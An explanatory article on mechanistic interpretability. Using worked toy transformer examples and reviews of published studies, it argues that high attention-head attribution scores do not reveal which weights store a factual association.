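# Why concentrated attention-head attribution does not show where a model stores knowledge

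## What head attribution measures and what storing a fact means

A large language model can complete the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", although nothing in the prompt mentions Paris, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Researchers call what a model can answer in this way its parametric knowledge. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have long tried to find which parts of a model are responsible for such answers. Many of their methods examine attention heads, small units that carry information from one place in the text to another. A head attribution is any score that assigns each head a share of responsibility for an output.

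Head attribution scores are often concentrated, so in a model with hundreds of heads, a handful may account for most of the total. Anyone who wants to correct or delete a fact would like to know which weights store it. Whether a few high-scoring heads identify those weights depends on what the scores measure and on what it means for weights to store a fact.

### One fact on its way through a transformer

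*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. Here the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is being in a city, and the object is Paris. The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every word were one token, this prompt would have eight positions, of which the third and eighth matter most. The third, "Tower", is the last token of the subject and the first point at which the model has received the whole name. The eighth, "of", is the last token of the prompt, and the model computes its prediction from the vector there. So whatever the model holds about the tower has to get from the third position to the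 eighth.

At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}_i^{l,h} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $h$ runs over the heads of that layer. The stream does no processing of its own, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stressed; it is simply the sum of the original encoding and everything that earlier components wrote. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at "of" by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score per possible next token, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. (Transformers also rescale the vector before each of these steps.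 The formulas below leave that out.)

Heads are the only components that move information between positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head writes

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{l,h}\; x_j^{l-1}\, W_{OV}^{l,h}$$

The attention weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive and sum to one over the positions $j$. The head computes them by comparing the vectors at $i$ and $j$ using its query and key matrices. The OV map $W_{OV}$, the product of the head's value and output matrices, turns what the head reads into what it writes. Elhage and colleagues' main observation about heads was that where a head reads from is separable from what it does with the content. To bring "Paris" to the last position, a head needs a sizeable attention weight from "of" to "Tower" and an OV map that turns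 something in the vector at "Tower" into something that raises the Paris logit. The OV map passes through a space of often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream can have tens of thousands in a large model, so a head carries only part of what is in the vector.

Attention weights alone are therefore a poor attribution score. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers drastically altered attention patterns and got the same predictions. The methods below score a head's output, and in most cases the effect of changing it.

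The remaining component is the MLP layer, a feed-forward block that acts on each position separately. At "Tower" it has access only to the vector at "Tower", and information about "Eiffel" is in that vector only if an earlier head put it there. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote the layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

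Each key $k_u$ is a pattern that the layer compares with its input. The function $g$ turns the match into a coefficient, and the layer adds the value $v_u$ multiplied by that coefficient. A key that matches the Eiffel Tower and a value that contains Paris would together form an entry in a lookup table.

The algebra holds for any MLP layer, but the claim that trained models store facts there is a further hypothesis. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the memory view as one interpretation of the layer. Meng and colleagues adopted a variant in which the layer's second matrix as a whole, rather than each neuron, works as the memory. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall the subject's properties at the subject's last token, and that attention heads in higher layers then copy the result to the end of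 the prompt. If they are right, the Paris fact is stored in MLP layers and reaches the end of the prompt through attention heads.

### Five ways to score a component

A component can affect the answer directly or indirectly, through later layers, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines both effects. The total effect is how much the answer changes when we change the component's output and let every later component recompute. The direct effect is how much the answer changes when we make the same change but hold all other components at their original values, so that only the component's own term in the final sum differs. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

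Therefore, only a component that writes at the last position can have a direct effect on the answer. An MLP layer at "Tower" has a direct effect of zero, whatever its weights contain, because its output can reach the last position, "of", only through an attention head.

Direct logit attribution takes what a component $c$ writes at the last position, $f^c(x)$, and multiplies it by the column of $W_U$ that belongs to the answer:

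$$\mathrm{DLA}_c = f^c(x)\, W_U^{\text{Paris}}$$

With the final rescaling held fixed, the scores of all components and of the original encoding add up to the Paris logit, so it is natural to call them shares. Computing the scores takes only one run of the model. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often score the difference between two answers, such as Paris minus Rome. The method measures only direct effects. Measuring indirect effects requires intervening in the model, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out.

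Ablation is the simplest intervention. It replaces the component's output with an uninformative value $\tilde h$ and records how far the answer's logit falls:

$$\Delta_c = f_{\text{Paris}}(x) - f_{\text{Paris}}\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f^c = \tilde h)\big)$$

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter forces on the component. This value may be a vector of zeros, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on an unrelated prompt. Testing every head separately takes one evaluation per head. Because later layers run on the altered input, ablation measures a total effect, including any self-repair, in which later components compensate for the ablated one.

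Activation patching replaces the output with a more carefully chosen value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs: a clean run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", a corrupted run on "The Colosseum is in", and a patched run on the Colosseum prompt in which one component gets its output from the clean run. With $LD$ for the Paris logit minus the Rome logit, the score is

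$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean answer, and a score of 0 means that it changed nothing. This too is a total effect, unless the experimenter restricts the patch to the path from the component to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. Neither result implies the other. They also note that patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here ask where a landmark is, so patching does not detect a component that only establishes that the answer should be a place.

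Attribution patching estimates the same quantity without a separate run for each component. It multiplies the difference between the two outputs by the gradient of the metric $m$ (for instance the logit difference) in the corrupted run:

$$\big(f^c(x_{\text{clean}}) - f^c(x_{\text{corrupted}})\big) \cdot \nabla_{f^c}\, m(x_{\text{corrupted}})$$

The gradient passes through all later layers, so this approximates a total effect. Two forward passes and one backward pass can score the whole model. The drawback is that the method approximates a curved function with a straight line. Suppose a later head gives some position an attention weight of 0.01. The slope of that weight with respect to its underlying score is also about 0.01, so the linear estimate is close to zero. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the underlying score has changed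 by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. Here that is 4.6, which would raise the weight to roughly one half.

Causal tracing is Meng and colleagues' version of patching, and it needs only one prompt. They added random noise to the encodings of the subject tokens, which usually destroys the answer, and then restored the clean state at one position and layer. The score is the recovered probability of the object $o$:

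$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noised, one state restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues called the effect of restoring a hidden state an indirect effect, because the state lies between the subject and the output. In McGrath and colleagues' terms it is a total effect, because the restored state acts through every later layer. Meng and colleagues traced whole hidden states, MLP layers and attention layers, which are coarser units than single heads.

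### Storage, extraction and routing

All five methods read or change activations, the temporary values a model computes for a particular prompt, but none of them changes the weights. Storage is a claim about weights, so the clearest way to define it and distinguish it from two other roles is to ask what would happen if someone replaced a component's weights and left the rest of the model unchanged.

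A component stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if its weights determine which city the model associates with the tower. Replacing those weights with the ones the component would have learned from training text that placed the tower in Rome would make the model answer "Rome", but it would still put the Louvre in Paris. The change would affect only one subject, the Eiffel Tower, and one relation, its location.

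A component performs extraction (some papers say retrieval) when it selects an attribute already present in a representation and carries it to the output position. If the vector at "Tower" already contains both the city and the country, replacing a head that picks out cities with one that picks out countries changes the answer to "France". The same replacement changes the Colosseum's answer from "Rome" to "Italy". Both new answers are true, and the new head's weights did not have to contain anything about either landmark. A worse replacement might raise the logit for Rome whenever the vector contains any information about Paris, but the model would then place the Louvre in Rome too.

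A component has a routing role if it determines which position or content a head reads, without supplying the content. For example, suppose the prompt is "Unlike the Colosseum, the Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If a head's query and key matrices are replaced so that it reads from "Colosseum", the model may well answer "Rome". This changes which building the model answers about, but not the stored facts about either building.

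These replacements are hard to tell apart on the original prompt alone, since each can make the model lose the answer "Paris". The differences appear only with other subjects and relations. The roles also don't match the types of component one to one. A head's query and key matrices do routing and its OV map may do extraction, but the architecture also allows an OV map to store an association. In small models with no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raised the score of "nes", as in Knesset, when "Israel" appeared earlier in the text and the current token was "K". A fact can also be spread over many components, in which case whether any one of them stores it is a matter of degree.

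### From a concentrated score to a location

Finding that a few heads hold most of the attribution score does not show that the fact is stored in those heads. That inference has three gaps, which concern role, method and intervention.

An attention head can matter to an answer without storing it. A head that extracts Paris from the vector at "Tower" can be indispensable without containing the fact. This distinction is easy to miss because the usual vocabulary describes both roles in the same terms. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, draws a conclusion about location from a measurement of effect. It says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere".

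The concentration may come partly from the scoring method. Direct logit attribution gives zero to everything that happens at "Tower", so all the credit must go to components at the last position. With ablation and patching, the result depends on the replacement value, the pair of prompts and the metric, and self-repair can lower the score of a head that normally contributes heavily to the answer.

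Knowing where a fact is stored may not show which components to edit to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) distinguish localisation, which identifies the components responsible for a behaviour, from editing, which changes components to change the behaviour. They tested the usual assumption that one should localise first and then edit the components found, by comparing causal tracing with edits to the MLP layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The assumption failed in these tests, although they call it reasonable.

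## Why a head can earn full credit for a fact it does not hold

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how an attention head can get full credit for a fact that another component stores. It also shows that a head that stores the fact itself can get exactly the same scores.

### Case A: the head copies the answer

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" again. Suppose that earlier layers have already combined "Eiffel" and "Tower", so that the vector at "Tower" identifies the building, and that only one MLP layer and one attention head remain. The residual stream has two perpendicular directions, $p$ for Paris and $r$ for Rome. The Paris logit is the amount of $p$ in the final vector at "of", and the Rome logit is the amount of $r$. The vectors at all positions start with no $p$ or $r$ in them.

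The MLP layer has an entry for the tower. Its key matches the vector at "Tower", and its value adds 3 units of $p$ there. At "of" no entry matches. The head then reads from "Tower" with an attention weight of 0.9, and the other 0.1 goes to positions that contain neither $p$ nor $r$. Its OV map copies both directions unchanged, so at "of" it writes

$$0.9 \times (3p)\,W_{OV} = 2.7\,p$$

The Paris-minus-Rome logit is therefore 2.7, and the model answers "Paris".

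Direct logit attribution gives the head 2.7 and the MLP layer 0, because the MLP layer writes at "Tower" and not at "of". Ablation gives them equal credit: zeroing the head's output lowers the logit difference by 2.7, and so does zeroing the MLP layer's output, since the head then has nothing to copy. The two reductions add up to 5.4, twice the original logit difference, because both components are necessary for the same 2.7.

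Trained models show a similar overlap. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much more an ablation affects factual tokens than function words. This gap was no larger after ablating MLP and attention layers together than after ablating the MLP layers alone. Components in series would produce this result, but so could other kinds of redundancy.

Activation patching also gives the head and the MLP layer equal scores. On the corrupted prompt about the Colosseum, the MLP layer writes 3 units of $r$ and the logit difference is −2.7. Copying in the clean output of either the head or the MLP layer restores the logit difference to +2.7, so each scores 1. Attribution patching gives the same scores, because everything after the MLP layer is linear as long as the attention weights stay fixed.

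If we change only the value in the tower's MLP entry, to 3 units of $r$, the head copies the new value, the logit difference becomes −2.7, and the model answers "Rome". It still places the Louvre in Paris, because the Louvre has its own entry. The head's weights are unchanged and never contained anything about the Eiffel Tower, yet direct logit attribution gave the head all the credit.

### Case B: the head stores the answer

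In the second network the MLP layer supplies only the tower's identity, in a form that the head can read. At "Tower" it writes 3 units of a direction $t$, which stands for this building and has no component along $p$ or $r$. For the Colosseum it writes 3 units of another direction, $c$. The head's OV map turns $t$ into $p$ and $c$ into $r$. With the same attention weight of 0.9, the head writes

$$0.9 \times (3t)\,W_{OV} = 2.7\,p$$

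This time the head stores the fact. Changing its OV map to send $t$ to $r$ makes the model answer "Rome" for the tower. The Louvre has its own identity direction, which the OV map still sends to $p$.

None of the scores registers the difference:

| | Case A: MLP layer | Case A: head | Case B: MLP layer | Case B: head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Loss when ablated | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
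| Activation patching score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stores the fact | yes | no | no | yes |

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) explains why patching and ablation cannot show whether a component added new information or passed on what it had received. Replacing a component's activation also overwrites everything that earlier components put into it.

More detailed versions of the scores have the same problem. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits a head's direct logit attribution by the token it reads from. This helps separate the subject's contribution from the relation's, but in both networks here all 2.7 comes from "Tower". It also warns that the split can mislead in longer contexts, where models may keep information on intermediate tokens.

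Another idea is to pass a head's credit back to the components that wrote its input. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) does this with three equally weighted branches, one each for the components that shaped the head's query, key and value. The value branch sends a third of the head's credit to the MLP layer in both cases. This seems better than sending none in Case A, but in Case B the MLP layer supplied only an identity. The rule measures each component's share after the OV map has transformed it, so it counts any association inside the OV map as part of the input.

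Working out which component comes first does not show where a fact is stored either. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. They masked the subject, then restored clean states at its position. Restoring layers 0 to 8 recovered 0.946 of the effect, and restoring layers 18 to 25 recovered 1.012, so either block seemed sufficient. When they restored one block while holding the other at its corrupted values, the late block still recovered 1.012, but the early block recovered only 0.019. They concluded that the early layers are the source of the fact and the late layers are a conduit.

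The experiment is good evidence that the two blocks work in series. But in Case B the same procedure would identify the MLP layer as the source and the head as the conduit, even though the head stores the fact. Guo, Mao and Guo have other evidence for early lookup. When they restored only MLP outputs, the early block recovered 0.917 and the late block 0.207.

A head can also come before the component that stores the answer. Suppose it carries the tower's identity to the token "of", where an MLP layer turns it into Paris. Direct logit attribution gives all the credit to the MLP layer and none to the head, although the model needs both. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes this arrangement for memorised sequences, with heads conveying which sequence the model is reading and MLP layers storing the memories. In this case the component that stores the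 answer gets the highest direct score, but only because it happens to write last.

### Tests that separate storage, extraction and routing

One test is to look for the attribute before the head reads it. The vector at "Tower" already contains 3 units of $p$ in Case A and none in Case B. In a real model nobody knows $p$ in advance, so researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier or linear map that predicts the city from the vector.

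A probe can give a false positive. In Case B, a probe trained on the Eiffel Tower could learn that $t$ goes with Paris, which is the association that the head's OV map holds. Training the probe on some landmarks and testing it on others avoids this problem. A probe that learned to recognise $p$ from the Louvre will also work for the Eiffel Tower if the tower's vector contains $p$, but it will do no better than chance if the vector contains only an arbitrary identity.

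In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on five pretrained models, keeping training and test subjects apart in this way. The probes mapped the subject's vector to the output direction of the correct answer. For facts about people, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank) was 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, so the attribute becomes easier to read as the subject passes through the model. The 0.44 at the input complicates this result, because a real name can be evidence of a birthplace or a language before the model has retrieved anything.

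A successful probe also does not show whether the head uses what the probe found. The experimenter can check by replacing $p$ with $r$ in the vector at "Tower", just before the head reads it. In Case A the answer becomes "Rome". In Case B there is no $p$ to replace, and adding $r$ does not change the OV map's output, so the model still answers "Paris". Ravfogel and colleagues ran this kind of check in small networks they had trained themselves. Changing the attribute for one relation changed the answer for that relation and left the subject's other answers mostly unchanged. For the pretrained models, their only evidence comes from probes, and they acknowledge that it is correlational.

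Patching the path from an MLP layer to a head is a weaker substitute. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for the MLP layers that look up facts in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they used probes, whose accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8. CounterFact, a dataset of mixed facts, has too many possible answers for such probes, so they instead chose the MLP layers that affected the answer through the components that write to the output. The MLP layer in Case B would also pass that test, because it supplies the identity the head needs. The evidence here that the chosen layers look up facts is therefore weaker for CounterFact than for the sports facts.

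The second test applies the definition of storage directly by changing a component's weights and checking which answers change. In Case B, editing the MLP layer to write $c$ instead of $t$ at "Tower" would make the model answer "Rome" with the head unchanged, just as in Case A. But any other head that reads the building's identity would now supply the Colosseum's age and builders, because the edit changed the identity represented at "Tower". Editing a stored location would leave other facts about the tower unchanged, so the test has to include other relations as well as other landmarks.

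Ravfogel and colleagues ran a version of this test with the usual roles reversed. They trained single-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with between 2 and 16 relations, and then froze the networks. They drew up new random facts and recalculated only the subject embeddings, the vectors that encode each subject at the input, to encode the new answers. The frozen MLP layer answered the new questions with what they call substantial accuracy. Its weights could not have stored those answers. It had learned extraction, which means selecting the attribute for a given relation from whatever the embedding contained.

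In a control, Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the embeddings at random values throughout training. The networks could still memorise the facts, given enough dimensions, but the attention and MLP weights now had to store them. The same architecture, trained on the same kind of data, can therefore store facts in different places depending on which weights are trained. They also prove that the MLP layer is dispensable in principle. If the embeddings store every fact, one attention head per relation can select the answer, and direct logit attribution would then credit those heads with facts that are stored in the embeddings.

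Rewriting by hand is harder in large models, so researchers instead swap weights between two versions of a model, one of which has learned something the other has not. Nief and colleagues do this for newly learned facts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do it for instruction following in *Weight Patching*, reasoning that a module with a large effect may only be aggregating or amplifying signals from earlier modules.

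A head stores the facts only if its OV map holds a separate association for each landmark, as in Case B. Showing that the OV map transforms its input is not enough. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes heads that transform what they read instead of copying it, in tasks where the prompt contains the source of the answer. A head that applied one general conversion to every city would also transform its input, but it would be doing extraction.

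Routing needs a separate test. Case A can be extended to the prompt "Unlike the Colosseum, the Eiffel Tower is in the city of" by adding an earlier head that writes a signal at "of", which makes the copying head read from the second building. If the copying head puts 0.45 of its attention on each building without this signal, it writes 1.35 units each of $p$ and $r$, and the logit difference falls from 2.7 to 0. Ablating the earlier head therefore lowers the logit difference as much as ablating the tower's MLP entry does.

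Repeating both ablations with the copying head's attention weights held at their original values separates the two. Ablating the earlier head now has no effect, because all it did was set those weights, while ablating the MLP entry still causes a drop of 2.7. Chen and colleagues' separate branches for query, key and value give related information without an intervention. On a name-copying task in GPT-2 small, a group of heads that earlier work had identified as steering the copying heads was typically the strongest input to their queries, but appeared only about half the time on the key side.

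### One head and a thousand facts

So far the network has stored facts about one landmark at a time. Researchers usually average scores over many prompts, which gives the head a further advantage.

Extend Case A to 1,000 landmarks. Each has its own entry in the MLP layer, all of them share the one head, and the test set has one prompt for each. The metric is now the correct city's logit minus that of a wrong city. Ablating the tower's entry costs 2.7 on the tower's prompt and nothing on the other 999. Ablating the head costs 2.7 every time. The averages are

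$$\bar\Delta_{\text{entry}} = \frac{2.7 + 999 \times 0}{1000} = 0.0027 \qquad\quad \bar\Delta_{\text{head}} = \frac{1000 \times 2.7}{1000} = 2.7$$

The head scores a thousand times as much as the entry that stores the tower's location, although the two score the same on the tower's own prompt. The entries together account for 2.7, the same as the head, but a ranking of single components lists the head first, followed by many entries with similarly low scores.

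A component that has an effect $e$ on a fraction $f$ of the prompts, and none on the rest, has an average effect of $fe$. Weights that store a single fact have a small $f$, since they affect only prompts about one subject and relation. A component used for every fact has an $f$ of 1. Averaging over facts therefore favours shared components because they act on every fact, which also makes them poor candidates for storing any particular one.

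Averaging over different phrasings of one fact avoids this problem, as long as the entry's key matches all of them. The average over other facts is then a useful baseline. The effect on the tower's prompts minus the average effect on prompts about other facts is 2.7 for the tower's entry and 0 for the head.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how many of the top-scoring components are shared across prompts, using five models and six tasks that included arithmetic, copying from the prompt and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of components, counting each attention head and each whole MLP layer as one component. They then kept the components that appeared in the sets for at least half of a task's prompts. With their main scoring method, these covered a median of 88.6% of an individual prompt's set. When they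 scored single MLP neurons instead, the figure was 3.9%, so the neurons that matter for one prompt are mostly different from those that matter for another.

The recurring components were also not very specific to any task. Under the main scoring method, ablating another task's set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less than ablating the task's own. Most of the components that the tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP layers, and the few attention heads among them had general-purpose roles. None of the six tasks is a pure test of factual recall, so these numbers do not carry over directly to facts like the tower's. But they do show that a component can recur on nearly every prompt without being specific to what the prompts are about.

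### Counting neurons, heads or layers

The thousandfold gap in the worked example depends on counting every MLP entry separately. Ablate the whole MLP layer as one unit and the loss is 2.7 on every prompt, level with the head. No weight has changed, only the way of grouping them. (Direct logit attribution still gives the layer zero.)

The result changes again if we compare the head with a single entry per weight. If the head works in 64 dimensions, its four matrices have 256 weights for every dimension of the residual stream, while a neuron's key and value together have 2. The head's lead therefore shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to about 8.

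The choice of unit can also hide storage inside a head. Extend Case B to 1,000 landmarks and let the OV map hold every association. The head again averages 2.7, and subtracting the baseline from other facts again leaves 0, although this head stores all 1,000 facts. Removing one association at a time from the OV map would give 0.0027 for each, just as for the MLP entries. So when a study finds that heads are concentrated and MLP neurons diffuse, part of the contrast may come from splitting the MLP layers into small pieces while keeping each head whole. (Whether real OV maps hold many facts in this way is an empirical matter.)

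Using large units, such as whole MLP layers, does not necessarily make the comparison with heads fair, because a lookup can spread over several layers. If ten MLP layers each added 0.3 units of $p$ at "Tower", ablating any one of them would give a score of only 0.27, a tenth of the head's. Guo, Syed and colleagues expected scores based on the output to favour shared extraction components over more diffuse lookup layers for this sort of reason. For 16 facts from CounterFact, they compared sets of components with equal numbers of parameters. The set that attribution patching selected included 50% of the parameters in the extraction heads and 9.1% of those in the lookup layers.

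Heads are much smaller than MLP layers, so it is fairer to compare the lookup layers with the extraction MLPs, the MLP layers that write directly to the answer. These have about as many parameters as the lookup layers. Attribution patching showed a clear bias towards extraction, selecting 60% of the extraction MLPs. Causal tracing did not show this bias, selecting 30% of the extraction heads, 30% of the extraction MLPs and 36.4% of the lookup layers. Both results depend on labels from path patching.

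In LLaDA-8B, Guo, Mao and Guo found that the ranking of attention and MLP layers reversed depending on whether they tested layers singly or in blocks. MLP layers dominated when they tested ten neighbouring layers at a time. When they tested one layer at a time, the first layer's attention scored about 0.23 and no MLP layer scored more than about 0.03. Yet MLP layers 1 to 8 together recovered 0.781, far more than the sum of their separate scores, and with the first layer's attention they recovered 0.943.

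Letting the subject's tokens read only from the words that express the relation preserved 84% of that first attention layer's effect. So the layer mainly moves information from those words to the subject's tokens, where the MLP layers use it to look up the answer. A map of single layers would have made this attention layer seem the obvious place to look for the fact.

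## Heads that extract a subject's attributes

Trained models are harder to analyze than the two small networks, but a few studies from 2023 and 2024 traced most of the path that facts take from the subject to the answer. All of these studies found that heads in the middle and upper layers carry attributes from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt. Their explanations of how the model selects the right attribute differ, and one study found signs that some heads also store facts.

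### From the subject to the last token

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the largest GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers). They drew prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" from CounterFact. For each model, they kept about 1,200 that it answered correctly.

Their first experiment, attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another by setting the score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They did this in every head across a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J). When the last position could not attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. When it could not attend to the other tokens, which express the relation, the probability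 fell by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation first and the subject's information afterwards. In GPT-2, letting it attend to only the subject's last token usually left the prediction intact, while letting it attend to only an earlier subject token typically lowered the probability by 50% to 100%.

A knockout shows that information has to travel between two positions, but it gives little evidence of where the information came from. Blocking the head's access to the subject removes the answer whether the head copies it (Case A) or stores it (Case B). The 60% is also somewhat inflated, because the subject comes first in some prompts, and these models do badly when they cannot read the first token, whatever it is. When the first position was left unblocked, the largest drop was 40%.

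To find out what the subject's vector contains before the heads use it, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as the model does with its final vector to predict the next token. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". They then measured the attributes rate, which is the share of the top 50 tokens that appear among the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. It rose to nearly 50% at the subject's last token, far higher than at other positions. For the average of the subject's input embeddings, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

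Geva and colleagues next zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive layers at that position. In GPT-2, removing early MLP layers cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. They call the process that adds these attributes to the subject's vector enrichment. The attributes rate is better evidence of where the attributes come from than any score based on the final answer, because it is measured on the vector before the extracting heads use it.

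The evidence has two gaps. The attributes rate counts related words, so a vector can score well on "hockey" and "NHL" without containing the attribute a prompt asks for. Zeroing ten layers removes everything they would have written, including whatever identifies the subject, so any later layers that do part of the lookup also lose their input.

The last step is extraction. At each layer, Geva and colleagues checked which token the attention layer's total output at the last position raised most. If that token was the model's final answer, they counted an extraction event. They did the same for MLP layers. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one such event.

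| Layers scored at the last position | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention layers, subject's last token blocked | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| Attention layers, all subject tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention layers, all other tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| MLP layers, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Attention layers lead MLP layers by roughly two to one, but this count leaves out the early MLP layers that write at the subject. The result supports the claim that attention does most of the extraction for these prompts, but it is not evidence about which weights store the facts.

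Blocking the subject more than halves the attention layers' rate, as expected if they read the answer from the subject's position. The rate doesn't fall to zero, and Geva and colleagues acknowledge that subject information may have already spread to other tokens in earlier layers. The relation alone may also make some common answers likely.

They also found that the attention layer does not merely pass on whatever is most prominent in the subject's vector. At extraction events, the answer ranked first in the attention layer's output but, on average, only about 1,000th in the subject's vector, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. This result does not show where the attribute is stored. The subject's vector may contain the attribute in a direction that the unembedding matrix decodes poorly, in which case the head converts it to one that the matrix decodes well, or the attribute may be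 nearly absent from the vector, in which case the OV map supplies it.

A further test gave later attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject's vector, and the extraction rate in GPT-2 fell by up to 50%. This suggests that the heads depend on what the intervening layers add. The head in Case B does too, so the same substitution would also impair it.

### Associations in the heads' own weights

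Geva and colleagues did look inside the heads, and what they found complicates the view that heads only carry facts. For each head they computed

$$G^{l,h} = E^{\top}\, W_{OV}^{l,h}\, E$$

where $E$ contains one embedding vector per token. Each row of $G$ shows which tokens the head would raise if it read a given token's embedding. For every extraction event, they checked whether the answer was among the top ten tokens in the row of any of the subject's tokens. Some head met this condition in 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J.

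In GPT-2 these matches involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and the strongest mappings in their OV maps covered hundreds of associations across many relations. Geva and colleagues call these heads knowledge hubs. Head attribution would rank them highly, and in this case at least some of the content seems to be in their weights.

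The examples vary in how specific they are. One head maps "iPod" to "Apple", and another maps "ito", the end of baseball player Barry Zito's name, to "pitcher". Others map "Finland" to "Finnish", "stadt" to "Germany" and "Hiro" to "Japanese". Changing the "iPod" entry would affect a few facts about one product line, so that entry nearly fits the definition of storage. Changing the "Finland" entry would affect every Finnish subject whose vector already contains the country, so it looks more like a general conversion a head uses in extraction. The "stadt" entry is a useful guess about German place names.

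The test also has limits as a measure of storage. Real heads read enriched vectors instead of raw embeddings, and Geva and colleagues call their analysis an approximation. Finding an association in a matrix does not show that the model used it on that prompt. Showing that would require removing the association and checking the answer. Heads that favour country names will match many subjects by luck, so it would help to know how often wrong answers appear in the top ten. In most extraction events, no head passed the test.

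### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

Most of the rates above are for whole attention layers. *Summing Up the Facts* studied single heads, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, with 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. It split each head's direct logit attribution by source token, which is possible because a head's output at the last position $i$ is a sum over the positions it reads:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{h}\; x_j\, W_{OV}^{h}\, W_U^{\text{answer}}$$

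The terms for the subject's tokens add up to one subtotal, and those for the relation's tokens add up to another. If a head's average subject subtotal for a relation is more than ten times its relation subtotal, the paper calls it a subject head. It calls a head with the opposite imbalance a relation head, and any head in between a mixed head. The paper describes these boundaries as somewhat arbitrary.

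The relation heads are the hardest result to reconcile with the view that attribution shows where knowledge is stored. Given "plays the sport of", they raise the logits of many sports by similar amounts for every athlete. When the paper swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, performance did not fall on average. Because "basketball" is among the sports they raise, each head gets a positive score for the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, even though its output contains almost nothing about Jordan. Scoring the difference between two sports' logits would cancel most of this credit, because these heads raise both.

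Subject heads come closer to extracting attributes. The paper applied their OV maps and then the unembedding matrix directly to the subject's vector. One head's map gave basketball for Michael Jordan, soccer for David Beckham and tennis for Roger Federer. It gave no sport for Stephen Hawking, and "fight" for the Colosseum. Another head's map gave India for the Taj Mahal and Italy for the Colosseum.

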